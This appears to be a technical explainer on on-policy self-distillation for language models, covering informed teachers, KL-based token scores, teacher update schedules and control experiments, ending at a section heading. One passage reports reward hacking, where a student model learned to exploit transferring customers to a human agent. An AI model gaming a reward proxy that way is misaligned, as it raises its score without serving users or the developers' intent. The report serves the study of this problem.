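# Training language models with teachers that have seen the answer, and with verifiers and judges where no answer exists

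## What does it mean to train a model with a teacher that has seen the answer?

On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) is a method for improving a language model on problems with known answers. One copy of the model, the student, receives a problem and writes a response. A second copy, the teacher, receives the same problem together with the correct answer, and assigns its own probabilities to the tokens in the student's response. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The method dates from early 2026, though most of its parts are much older. By August 2026, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review by Robert and Qader (2026), put the number of works in the field at more than two hundred.

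### Tokens, probabilities and rollouts

Given some text, a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or part of one. The Qwen3 models, which researchers in this field use heavily, have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. To produce a response, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different responses. A rollout is one complete response that the student produces in this way during training.

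Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that some tokens become more probable in a given context and others less. Training methods differ largely in what they use to decide which probabilities to raise and which to lower.

### Three uses for a stored answer

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which introduced OPSD for mathematical reasoning, illustrates its prompts with a small calculus problem, finding the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The problem comes with a reference answer, which is an answer or worked solution that the dataset's makers accept as correct. Here it is a one-line solution ending in 14. A model can be trained on this example in three ways.

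The simplest method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. At each position in the worked solution, training raises the probability of the solution's next token. Every token gives the student some feedback, which is an advantage, but the student is trained to continue correct work that it would not have written. When it later writes alone, an early mistake leaves it continuing from text unlike what it was trained on, and errors compound. Researchers call this exposure bias.

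Imitation can even make a model worse. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on worked solutions, average accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell from 61.8% to 59.8% for the model with 8 billion parameters (weights), and from 37.1% to 35.8% for the one with 1.7 billion. They attributed the drop to the terse style of the solutions, which shortened the models' reasoning at test time. This problem is different from exposure bias, but both come from copying text unlike the student's own.

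Training with outcome rewards avoids the problem because the student writes the solutions itself. A program compares the final answer of each rollout with the stored one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, samples several rollouts for one problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight rollouts reach 14, each of the two gets a value of roughly +1.7 and each of the six failures gets roughly −0.6. Training then raises the probabilities of the tokens in the two successful rollouts and lowers the probabilities of those in the failures.

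All tokens in a rollout share that one value. If a response differentiates correctly and then makes an arithmetic error in the last line, training pushes down its correct steps as much as the wrong one. If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, every value is zero, and the student learns nothing from them, despite the compute used to generate them. This is common in practice. In Zhao and colleagues' GRPO run on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, more than half of the batches had reached this state within 100 training steps.

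The remaining option is for the student to write and for a teacher that sees the reference answer to score the student's text token by token. Distillation helps explain how a teacher can do this.

### Distillation, and a teacher with better information

Distillation trains one model to reproduce the output probabilities of another. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued that a full set of probabilities (a "soft target") carries information that a single correct label (a "hard target") cannot. In their speech-recognition test, a model trained on 3% of the data with hard targets reached 44.5% accuracy on test audio. Using soft targets from a model trained on all the data raised this to 57.0%, close to the 58.9% of a model trained on the full set.

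The usual measure of the gap between teacher and student is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one position in the text, with p_T(v) and p_S(v) as the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, it is

KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ_v p_T(v) · log [ p_T(v) / p_S(v) ]

The divergence is the average, over all possible tokens, of the log of the ratio between the teacher's probability and the student's, with each token weighted by the teacher's probability. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere and positive otherwise. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the student gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51, so the direction matters. The "forward" direction, written above, pushes the student to cover every option to which the teacher gives substantial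 probability. The reverse direction pushes it to concentrate on one of the teacher's high-probability options.

Classical distillation trains a language model on a fixed body of text, so, like other forms of imitation, it leaves a gap between the text the model trains on and the text it later writes. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the training text itself. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) proposed a general form of this method in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* to close the gap, and reported better results than common distillation methods on summarization, translation and arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) summarizes the method's appeal: supervised fine-tuning gives dense feedback on someone else's text, reinforcement learning gives sparse feedback on the model's own text, and on-policy distillation gives dense feedback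 on the model's own text. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use it after the initial training of their models.

Using a separate teacher requires running a second model, usually a larger one, alongside the student. OPSD instead starts the teacher and student from the same weights and gives the teacher extra information in its prompt, which contains the problem, the reference solution and an instruction to work the problem out afresh after understanding that solution. The student's rollout is added after this prompt, and the teacher computes a probability distribution at each position without generating any text. If the student has written that the derivative is 6x + 5 and the teacher's prompt contains 6x + 2, the teacher should assign the 5 a low probability, which directs the feedback to that token.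 The loss is roughly the average divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions along the rollout. A failed rollout still provides feedback, even when every other attempt at the problem has failed.

Privileged information is anything in the teacher's prompt that the student never sees, and a teacher with such a prompt is an informed teacher. The natural control is a problem-only teacher, which is the same model without the privileged information, because comparing the two shows how much the information adds. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, OPSD was only partly independent of stronger models, since a more powerful language model had written the worked solutions they trained on.

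### Where the idea came from

The phrase "privileged information" predates today's language models. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, started from the observation that a human teacher supplies explanations, comments and comparisons as well as right answers. They called this extra material "privileged" information, where Vapnik had earlier called it "hidden". Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the settled definition, information that is available in training but not at test time. In one of their examples, a program must classify a biopsy image as cancerous or healthy from the pixels alone. Past cases also come with a pathologist's report, which can help in building the classifier even though no report will exist when a surgeon needs a quick decision. Slides by Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, describe an experiment from the 2009 paper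 on telling handwritten fives from eights, in which the privileged information was poetic descriptions of the digits, coded for qualities such as tilt and aggressiveness.

In theory, this approach was attractive because a learner could need far fewer examples. Vapnik and Izmailov compare a fast and a slow rate of learning, which require about 320 and 100,000 training examples respectively to reach an error bound of the same order. The fast rate holds for an ideal teacher, who can say exactly how much the best possible rule misses each example by. Vapnik and Izmailov acknowledge that real teachers do not know this, but they hoped that good explanations would recover part of the gain.

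In all of this work, the student also received the correct label, and the privileged information was the additional explanation. A method such as OPSD instead gives the answer only to the teacher.

*Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) combined this idea with distillation. Its procedure trains a teacher on the privileged descriptions and records the teacher's soft predictions, then trains a student on the ordinary inputs using a mixture of those predictions and the true labels. In the biopsy example, the teacher would learn from the reports and the student from the images. The true labels give the student a chance to learn the right answer where the teacher is wrong, which it could not do by imitation alone.

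Two papers from 2022 trained language models in ways close to the present methods. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model with 6 billion parameters write out its reasoning for each question, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, and repeated the process. This loop stalls on its own, because questions that the model fails add nothing to the training data. For those questions, they therefore added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asked the model for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint and trained the model on that reasoning as if it had been produced unaided, a step they called rationalization. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the full method reached 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times the size. However, the method checked only the final answer, so poor reasoning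 that reached the right option could enter the training data.

In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) used one model as both teacher and student, with the same starting weights but different prompts. In one experiment, the teacher's prompt included a task description and worked examples, while the student saw only the bare input. On a score for word overlap with the expected output, the student rose from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with the teacher's 43.4. Zhao and colleagues call this the work most closely related to their method, OPSD, and describe its training signal as a plain sequence of tokens. But Snell and colleagues also matched token probabilities, which they approximated from 100 samples at a time. The remaining difference is that the student writes the text in OPSD, while the teacher writes it in context distillation.

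The methods that followed in 2026 differ mainly in what they show the teacher. OPSD uses a reference solution. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which a separate group proposed within days of OPSD, uses feedback from the environment, such as the error message from a program that crashed. A third method, SDFT, applies on-policy self-distillation to continual learning, where a model learns new tasks one after another. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) covers customer-service and travel-planning tasks. Its teacher saw the actions that a stronger model had taken in successful attempts, or a hint summarizing them, but no correct answer. The paper's main method, π-Distill, trains teacher and student together. A second method in the paper is also called OPSD, although it combines the teacher's feedback with an ordinary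 task reward.

### Tasks with no answer on record

Competition mathematics suits these methods because a program can check the answer to each problem, and there are large datasets of worked solutions. Code is nearly as convenient, since a program can run it. The methods are harder to apply to much of what people ask of language models. A travel plan can be good in many different ways, and a letter of advice may have no stored answer to compare it with, or the stored answer may be just one of several good ones.

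Developers have several substitutes for such cases. A learned verifier is a model that estimates whether a response is correct. A reward model scores the quality of a response, and learns to do so from comparisons between responses made by people or other models. A preference judge is a model instructed to pick the better of two responses, or to say how well one response meets stated criteria. A rubric is a list of such criteria for a particular prompt, each with a weight.

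Each of these signals is a proxy for the correctness or quality the developer wants, and a student can learn to increase the signal without improving the quality, which is called reward hacking. Penaloza and colleagues saw this in their customer-service environment, where the student could transfer a customer to a human agent. The student learned to exploit this option so consistently that they removed it. Stored answers are valuable largely because they are harder to game in this way. This raises the question of which tasks have a stored answer and what can replace it in those that don't.

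## How does the teacher's knowledge of the answer become a score for every token?

A language model can compute probabilities for text that it did not write. One pass over a prompt and an existing response gives the probability of every possible next token at each position in the response. The pass covers all positions at once, so it is much faster than generation, which produces one token at a time. OPSD computes two sets of probabilities for the student's response, one with the answer in the prompt and one without, and trains the student to reduce the difference between them.

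### One training step in OPSD

When the problem is to find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, the student's prompt contains the problem followed by "Answer:". The student generates a rollout from this prompt, which is the only text generated during the step. Zhao and colleagues draw one rollout per problem and cut it off at 1,024 tokens. They explain that OPSD does not check whether rollouts are correct because most have not ended by that point.

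The program then places the same rollout after the teacher's prompt. That prompt already contains a finished solution, and the instruction to solve the problem afresh is there only to make a new attempt a natural continuation. The teacher generates no text, so it can use the solution only during a single pass over the student's text.

At each position, both copies have the same student-written tokens behind them, and each outputs its own probabilities for the next token. The loss averages the divergence between the two:

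L(θ) = E_(x, y\*) E_ŷ [ (1/|ŷ|) · Σ_n D( p_T(· | x, y\*, ŷ_<n) ‖ p_S(· | x, ŷ_<n) ) ]

Here x is the problem, y\* is the reference solution, and ŷ is the student's rollout of |ŷ| tokens. The tokens before position n are ŷ_<n. The teacher's and student's probabilities are p_T and p_S, and the dot means they cover the whole vocabulary. D is a divergence, such as the KL divergence in either direction. The sum adds up the divergence at every position, and the two E symbols average the result over the problems in the dataset and the rollouts the student might produce. Training changes the student's weights, θ, to reduce L.

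To reduce the loss, the training program follows its gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight. The program computes the gradient through the student's probabilities only and treats the teacher's as constants. Otherwise, training could also reduce the loss by moving the teacher towards the student until the answer no longer affected the teacher's probabilities. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) point out this risk in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the paper that introduced SDPO.

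### A worked example

Suppose the student has written "f′(x) = 6x +" and the next token can only be 5, 2 or 3. The correct token is 2. The student gives 5 the highest probability, but the teacher, which has the solution in its prompt, gives 2 the highest probability.

| | 5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Token score | −1.10 | +0.85 | 0 |
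| Change in logit, forward KL | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Change in logit, reverse KL | −0.42 | +0.38 | +0.04 |

The forward KL is 0.2·ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.7·ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.1), or about 0.37. The reverse KL is 0.6·ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.3·ln(0.3/0.7) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.1), or about 0.40. The token score is the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's. It is negative for 5, positive for 2, and zero for 3, to which both copies give the same probability. The reverse KL is the average token score under the student's probabilities, with the sign flipped.

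The last two rows of the table show how training changes each token's logit, the raw number that a model outputs for a token before converting all such numbers into probabilities. Raising one logit makes that token more probable and the others less probable. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, a 2026 study of distillation, derives the gradients for forward and reverse KL. Under forward KL, a training step changes each token's logit in proportion to p_T − p_S. Under reverse KL, the change is proportional to p_S · (token score + reverse KL). Both lower the logit of 5 and raise that of 2 by similar amounts. Reverse KL also raises the logit of 3 a little, because its score of zero is higher than the average of −0.40.

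A version of the loss that needs less compute uses only the token the student wrote. If the student wrote 5, its score of −1.10 lowers the logit of 5 and raises those of 2 and 3 in proportion to their current probabilities, three to one. This update reflects that 5 was a poor choice, but not that the teacher favoured 2. If the student wrote 2, the score of +0.85 raises the logit of 2 directly, and if it wrote 3, nothing changes. Over many samples, these updates average to the reverse KL row of the table, but any single update can be far from that average.

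### Forward or reverse divergence

The two directions give similar results in this example because the student already gives 2 a reasonable probability. If the student instead gave 2 a probability of 0.001 and 5 a probability of 0.899, with the teacher unchanged, forward KL would raise the logit of 2 by 0.70 and reverse KL would raise it by only 0.008. Reverse KL would raise the logit of 3 by 0.13, far more than that of the correct token. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) explains that the reverse KL gradient for a token is multiplied by the student's probability for it, so it vanishes for tokens that the student almost never produces, which is where the student has the most to learn from the answer.

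Zhao and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL by training the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each. They tested it on the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 math competition, sampling 12 responses to each problem. The model started at 36.7% accuracy. With forward KL, it reached 43.9% after 50 training steps and 41.1% after 100. With reverse KL, it reached 37.5% and then fell to 35.0%, below its starting point. They also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each copy with a mixture of the two and averages the two divergences. With it, the model reached 36.9% and then 39.0%. They used forward KL in their other experiments.

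Other experiments are less consistent. Two papers applied self-distillation to diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Forward KL did best on every combination of task and model in *dOPSD* (2026), while reverse KL was clearly better in *Learning from the Self-future* (2026). Both papers explain their result by the fact that forward KL makes the student cover everything to which the teacher gives high probability. The first treats this as a way to absorb more information, while the second considers reverse KL more robust. In *Fewer Tokens, More Self-Teaching* (2026), which trained models to answer questions about images from fewer visual tokens, the two scored almost the same, with 82.3% for forward KL and 82.8% for reverse KL.

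In *LEAF-OPD*, forward KL did better when the useful feedback was confined to early tokens. This may explain why the results differ, since Zhao and colleagues used short rollouts. But their comparison covers only one small model and one exam, on which seven percentage points is about two problems, so it cannot establish a general rule.

### The whole vocabulary or one token

Comparing the full distributions takes a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, a rollout of 1,024 tokens requires more than 150 million probabilities for each copy. But the student gets information about every possible token at each position, not only the one it wrote.

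Zhao and colleagues found a small benefit from the full comparison on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model solved 84.1% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in eight attempts with the full vocabulary, and 82.1% with the sampled token alone. On HMMT 2025, another competition, the figures were 60.0% and 57.3%.

SDPO takes a middle course by comparing the two copies on the 100 tokens to which the student gives the highest probability and combining all the others into a single remainder. Hübotter and colleagues report that this adds almost no memory and loses little, since most of the vocabulary is irrelevant at any one position. One drawback is that a token with a high probability only under the teacher falls into the remainder, where its individual score is lost.

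### Style words and early tokens

A loss that treats all disagreement alike may mostly train the model on wording. Zhao and colleagues sorted the tokens from ten problems into mathematical terms, such as "factor" and "equation", and style words, such as "wait", "maybe" and "therefore". In the setting they used for training, the average divergence on the 1.7-billion-parameter model was 0.85 for style words and 0.14 for mathematical terms. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 0.79 and 0.06.

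Their remedy was to cap each vocabulary entry's contribution to the divergence at a position. Under forward KL, entry v contributes p_T(v) · log[p_T(v)/p_S(v)], and they replaced any contribution above a threshold τ with τ. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy collapsed without the cap but not with it. *Learning from the Self-future* adopted the same cap.

However, with the formula as written, the cap can reverse the feedback where the teacher disagrees most strongly. In the worked example, the token 2 contributes 0.59 to the forward KL. A cap of 0.3 would replace this term with a constant, which has no gradient, so the push towards 2 would disappear. The remaining terms, for 5 and 3, would together lower the logit of 2 by 0.09, whereas the uncapped loss raises it by 0.40. This can happen to a digit as easily as to a word like "wait", so much depends on the value of τ, which Zhao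 and colleagues did not tune.

Penaloza and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their agent tasks, where a few tokens that referred to the privileged information, such as "hint", had very high divergence. They penalized frequent use of such tokens, but this made little difference to the final results.

The scores also depend on whether each copy uses Qwen3's "thinking mode", in which the model reasons at length before answering, or responds directly. Zhao and colleagues turned thinking mode off for the student and on for the teacher because this produced the highest divergence on mathematical terms. It also produced the highest divergence on style words, and it meant that the two copies differed in more than their knowledge of the answer. The difference in mode seems to account for only a small part of the divergence. With thinking mode off for both copies of the smallest model, the divergence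 was already 0.68 for style words and 0.12 for mathematical terms.

Longer rollouts give the teacher more tokens to score, but when Zhao and colleagues raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy did not improve consistently on either of two competitions. They suggest that after a long stretch of the student's text, the next token becomes predictable even for the teacher, so the two copies' predictions become more similar. Early tokens may also matter more because they set the direction of the solution. They leave open whether longer rollouts would help on tasks that involve many turns or long-range planning.

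### Error messages and successful attempts

OPSD needs a worked solution for every problem, but SDPO can work without one because it builds the teacher's prompt from what happens after the student responds. If the student's program crashes, for example, the prompt may include the environment's error message, such as "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero", with the line number and the input that caused the crash. If another rollout for the same problem succeeded, the prompt can include it as a correct solution. The prompt ends with an instruction to solve the original question correctly, and the teacher scores the student's existing attempt, again without generating anything.

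Brief feedback can be enough to locate an error, even if it contains no corrected program. In a small example, Hübotter and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote a function that included n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With this sentence in the prompt, the token scores stayed close to zero across most of the program, and the disagreement was concentrated in the code that sets the range.

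SDPO's basic loss is the reverse KL, summed over the positions in the rollout. With f for the feedback and A_t(v) for the token score of v at position t, its gradient is

∇L = − E_y Σ_t Σ_v p_S(v | x, y_<t) · A_t(v) · ∇ log p_S(v | x, y_<t)

A_t(v) = log p_T(v | x, f, y_<t) − log p_S(v | x, y_<t)

Differentiating the reverse KL produces two terms. The first multiplies each token's score by the change in the student's probability for that token. The second is the sum of the changes in all the probabilities, which is zero because probabilities always total 1, so only the first term remains.

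This is the form of a policy gradient, the standard update in reinforcement learning. A policy gradient raises or lowers the log-probability of each action in proportion to its advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the average alternative. In GRPO, one advantage applies to every token in a rollout. SDPO gives a separate advantage to each token and to the tokens that the student could have written instead. Developers can therefore reuse existing reinforcement learning code by replacing the advantages with token scores. Each score measures how much the extra information changes the token's probability, so it depends on what the information is. As *AVSD* (2026) illustrates, teachers that see a full solution, only the final answer or part of the reasoning can each score the same token differently. Experiments are needed to show whether the score also measures a token's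 contribution to a correct answer.

The gradient treats the student's earlier tokens as fixed, so a token that sends the solution in a bad direction isn't penalized for the later disagreements between student and teacher that it causes. Hübotter and colleagues tried a gradient that includes this effect but found no measurable gain.

They also tested which information in the teacher's prompt helps the student most, using contest programming problems from LiveCodeBench. After 60 steps, the student reached 39.9% accuracy when the teacher saw only the output from running the program, 42.6% when it saw only a successful rollout, and 48.3% when it saw both. Adding the student's own attempt to the prompt with both reduced accuracy to 44.5%. With the attempt included, 30% of the programs the teacher itself generated produced the same output as the student's attempt, compared with 10% without it.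 Seeing the attempt seems to keep the teacher close to the student's approach.

Hübotter and colleagues also separated the effect of the information from the effect of scoring each token. They averaged all the token scores in a rollout and applied the average to every token, as GRPO does with its rewards. This outperformed GRPO, so part of the benefit came from the feedback itself, but it did worse than scoring tokens separately. Scoring the 100 most probable candidates at each position also did better than scoring only the most probable one.

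### A frozen or a moving teacher

The teacher and student start with the same weights. During training, the teacher can either keep those weights or update along with the student. An updated teacher could supply better targets, but it could also pick up the student's mistakes and reinforce them.

Zhao and colleagues froze the teacher because they found that this stabilized training and kept the student close to the original model. However, they note that training for more than 100 steps can still cause performance to collapse.

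Hübotter and colleagues compared four choices of teacher on programming problems, with three runs of each. When the teacher always used the student's latest weights, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. A frozen teacher gave 48.8%. The other two teachers changed slowly. One used an exponential moving average (EMA), which sets the teacher's weights at every step to 99% of their old value plus 1% of the student's, and gave 49.3%. The other used a trust region, which gave 50.6%. This method leaves the weights alone and blends the probabilities of the original and current teachers, counting the original more heavily. Avoiding the student's latest weights made the most difference. The slowly changing teachers did slightly better than the frozen one, by a margin not much larger than the variation between runs.

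In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared different intervals for updating the teacher. They used SDPO-style training on multiple-choice chemistry questions with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, copying the student's weights into the teacher every M steps. With M = 1, responses grew to almost 17,000 tokens within 14 steps and the researchers had to stop the run. With M = 2, accuracy after 100 steps was only 22.5%. Intervals from 3 to 20 steps gave between 59.6% and 67.3%, a frozen teacher gave 69.7%, and M = 50 gave the best result, 75.5%.

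Guo and colleagues conclude that the teacher must stay completely unchanged for long periods. The failures at M = 1 and M = 2 support this, but accuracy did not rise steadily with the interval, and was lower at M = 20 than at M = 3. The case for long intervals in the first 100 steps therefore depends heavily on the M = 50 run, in which the teacher changed only once before the last step.

Longer training reversed the ranking. The table shows accuracy on the chemistry test after 300 steps.

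| Teacher | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copied from the student every 50 steps | 0% |
| EMA, moving 4% towards the student at each step | 71.3% |
| Frozen at the start | 72.5% |
| Copied every 50 steps, then frozen from step 100 | 76.5% |
| Copied only when the student passes certain tests | 80.6% |

With copying every 50 steps, accuracy fell from 74.4% at step 187 to zero at step 189. Guo and colleagues trace the failure to the copy at step 150, made while the student's probabilities were unusually spread out. That copy turned a temporary disturbance into the target for all later training, and later copies reproduced a model that was already generating repetitive text. Training on the same schedule collapsed in all three chemistry runs and all three biology runs, but not on physics or tool use.

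The paper's solution, Consolidation-Gated Teacher Refresh, copies the student into the teacher only when three conditions hold: a minimum number of steps has passed since the last copy, the average reward has risen by a set amount since then, and the longest recent responses are not too long relative to the average. On chemistry, it copied the student at steps 45, 85 and 130 and not again. Removing the reward condition brought back the collapse, while removing one of the other two reduced final accuracy to 73.1% or 77.1%, depending on which was removed.

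The method did not collapse in any of the experiments and had the highest final accuracy on all four tasks, but its margin over EMA was sometimes tiny. On biology it scored 48.5% against EMA's 47.1%, a difference of less than one question on a 50-question test. The reward condition also requires a way to check answers, so the method cannot be applied directly to tasks without one. A frozen teacher needs no such check, and on chemistry it avoided collapse, though its accuracy was about eight percentage points lower.

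### Sampling from the teacher

In OPSD and SDPO, the teacher scores text that the student generates. If the student lacks the skills for a task, the teacher can only score poor attempts. Penaloza and colleagues faced this problem with customer-service and travel-planning tasks, where small models rarely succeed alone. In π-Distill, the informed teacher therefore generates the attempts, and training improves both the teacher and the student at once. The two share one set of weights and differ only in their prompts.

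The method has two objectives, both of which training tries to maximize:

J_teacher = E_(o ~ p_T) [ R(o) ] − β · KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

J_student = E_(o ~ p_T) [ (p_S(o) / p_T(o)) · R(o) ] − β · KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

Here o is a complete attempt generated by the teacher, including its reasoning and actions, R(o) is the reward that the environment gives it, and β sets the strength of the divergence penalty. The ratio in the student's objective weights each attempt by how likely the student would have been to produce it. The penalty is written the same way in both lines, but each objective treats the other model as constant. The penalty therefore keeps the teacher close to behaviour that the student could plausibly learn when the teacher is trained, and pulls the student towards the teacher when the student is trained.

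The full objective is α · J_teacher + (1 − α) · J_student. With α = 1, training directly improves only the teacher, and the student benefits through the shared weights. With α = 0, only the student learns directly from the teacher's attempts.

The teacher needs training because a small model does not necessarily use privileged information well. In some settings, the untrained model did worse with the information than without it. Training the teacher before the student would be simpler, but it gave worse results in early experiments, and it is unclear when the teacher is ready to be copied.

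No value of α was best everywhere. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, α = 1 gave the highest accuracy in travel planning (44.1%, compared with 40.7% for α = 0), and α = 0 gave the highest in customer service (31.1%, compared with 29.7% for α = 1). With α = 1 and little privileged information, the teacher could become almost identical to the student and learn to ignore that information. With α = 0, training suffered when the privileged information made the untrained teacher worse. Setting α to 0.5 avoided most of these failures and was the worst choice in only one of 16 comparisons. A penalty above zero helped reach the best result in 17 of 21 settings.

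The paper's second method, a reward-based version of OPSD, returns to sampling from the student. It maximizes the ordinary task reward minus β times the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher.

The two methods responded differently to the amount of privileged information. Penaloza and colleagues gave the teacher a stronger model's full tool calls, only the names of the tools, or a short hint that the model being trained had written from a successful attempt. π-Distill generally did better with information that changed the teacher's probabilities only slightly, because the student could more easily learn from the resulting attempts. The reward-based OPSD usually did best with the full tool calls. But in customer service, the full calls produced the largest divergence for the 8-billion-parameter model and its worst result, and its best score on the training tasks was lower than reinforcement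 learning achieved without privileged information.

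## Do models improve, and is it the answer that helps?

Models score higher after training with OPSD or SDPO, but the gain varies widely with model size and task. To test whether the answer in the teacher's prompt causes the gain, researchers must change or remove the answer and keep everything else the same. Four groups reported such experiments between August and October 2026. Much of the gain remained when the teacher had no solution to the problem.

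### The first results

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (1.7B, 4B and 8B) on mathematics problems with worked solutions. They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, three competitions of 30 problems each. The table shows accuracy averaged over 12 responses to each problem (Avg@12) and then over the three competitions.

| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
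|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.1% | 61.2% | 61.8% |
| GRPO, best result within 500 steps | 37.7% | 62.7% | 64.0% |
| OPSD, after 100 steps | 42.5% | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| OPSD, best result within 100 steps | 43.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |

On the smallest model, OPSD gained 5.4 points in 100 steps, while GRPO gained at most 0.6. On the 4B and 8B models, OPSD was behind GRPO after 100 steps, and at 4B it had barely improved on the untrained model. It leads at these sizes only in the last row, for which Zhao and colleagues chose the best of four checkpoints separately for each competition, and no single model achieved those averages. The best single checkpoint at both sizes was the one after 75 steps, which averages 62.8% at 4B and 64.3% at 8B, 0.1 and 0.3 points ahead of GRPO. Both leads are smaller than the 1.1 points that one problem out of 90 is worth, so the two methods are tied.

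The stronger result is that OPSD trained on much less generated text. It used one rollout of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each, so GRPO's limit per problem was 125 times as high. The comparison is not quite even, because OPSD had full worked solutions and GRPO used only the final answers.

Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with an improved version of GRPO. On contest programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6, the 8B Qwen3 model reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generations.

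The other main comparison covered undergraduate questions in chemistry, physics, biology and materials science, and a tool-use task in which the model must produce the correct call to a piece of software. The environment returned only a score, so the teacher saw only the student's own successful attempts. Across these tasks and two models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct, accuracy was 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with GRPO.

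SDPO's lead over GRPO was uneven across tasks and models. GRPO did better on biology with both models and on tool use with Olmo3. SDPO's largest win was in chemistry with Olmo3, where it scored 80.0% and GRPO scored 56.7%. SDPO's average lead across the other nine pairings of task and model was only about one point.

SDPO's teacher sees no stored solution, so these results cannot show what one contributes. The controlled experiments on that question use OPSD and mathematics.

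### A solution to a different problem

A worked solution gives the teacher the answer and the derivation, but it also puts orderly mathematical writing before the text that the teacher will score. Language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, so the solution could change the teacher's probabilities even if its content didn't help with the problem.

In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by giving the teacher a solution to the wrong problem. The teacher's prompt contains the student's problem and a different one from the same dataset, with the second problem's solution and a note that it is neither a solution nor a hint for the student's problem. The rollouts, the frozen teacher and the loss are the same as in OPSD. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT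 2025. The larger models start much lower than in Zhao and colleagues' tests because Ichihara and colleagues ran them with Qwen3's thinking mode off.

| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.9% | 18.7% | 20.4% |
| Teacher sees the right solution (OPSD) | 40.5% | 23.1% | 31.1% |
| Teacher sees another problem's solution | 41.2% | 26.1% | 41.4% |

The unrelated solution did better in eight of the nine pairings of model and competition, and was 0.07 points behind in the ninth. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of one to three points may mean little. Even so, nothing in these runs suggests the teacher needed the right solution.

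Ichihara and colleagues varied the extra material further, using the 4B model with thinking mode off as both teacher and student. In several of these runs, the teacher saw the same example throughout training. The problem was to find the smallest possible a + b + c, where a, b and c are positive integers and a/77 + b/91 + c/143 = 1. The correct answer is 79, but one version of the solution contained a false step and gave 81.

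| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| One fixed example with a false step and a wrong answer | 29.6% |
| The same example, solved correctly in 204 tokens | 28.5% |
| Solutions to various other problems | 26.1% |
| The fixed example, solved correctly in 742 tokens | 26.0% |
| The right solution (OPSD) | 23.1% |
| *The untrained model, for comparison* | *18.7%* |
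| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9% |
| The right final answer, with no derivation | 15.3% |
| A solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3% |
| Nothing | 0.8% |

A wrong solution to the wrong problem, repeated for every training example, produced a better student than the right solution did. But the 1 + 1 example severely damaged the model, which then wrote 19,000 tokens per response, about three times as many as after training with the other fixed examples. Giving the teacher only the right final answer worked far better than giving it no extra text, though the student still ended up worse than before training.

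Much of the drop in accuracy after training with physics examples may come from responses that never reached a proper answer. Only about half of the model's responses contained a final answer in the required format, compared with 90% to 95% after training with mathematics examples. The physics examples also differed from the mathematical ones in source, notation and length, and nobody had checked their solutions. Ichihara and colleagues therefore do not claim that the subject matter caused the drop. In a separate test, a teacher with geometry examples did about as well as one with algebra examples when the student was learning algebra.

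### Thinking mode

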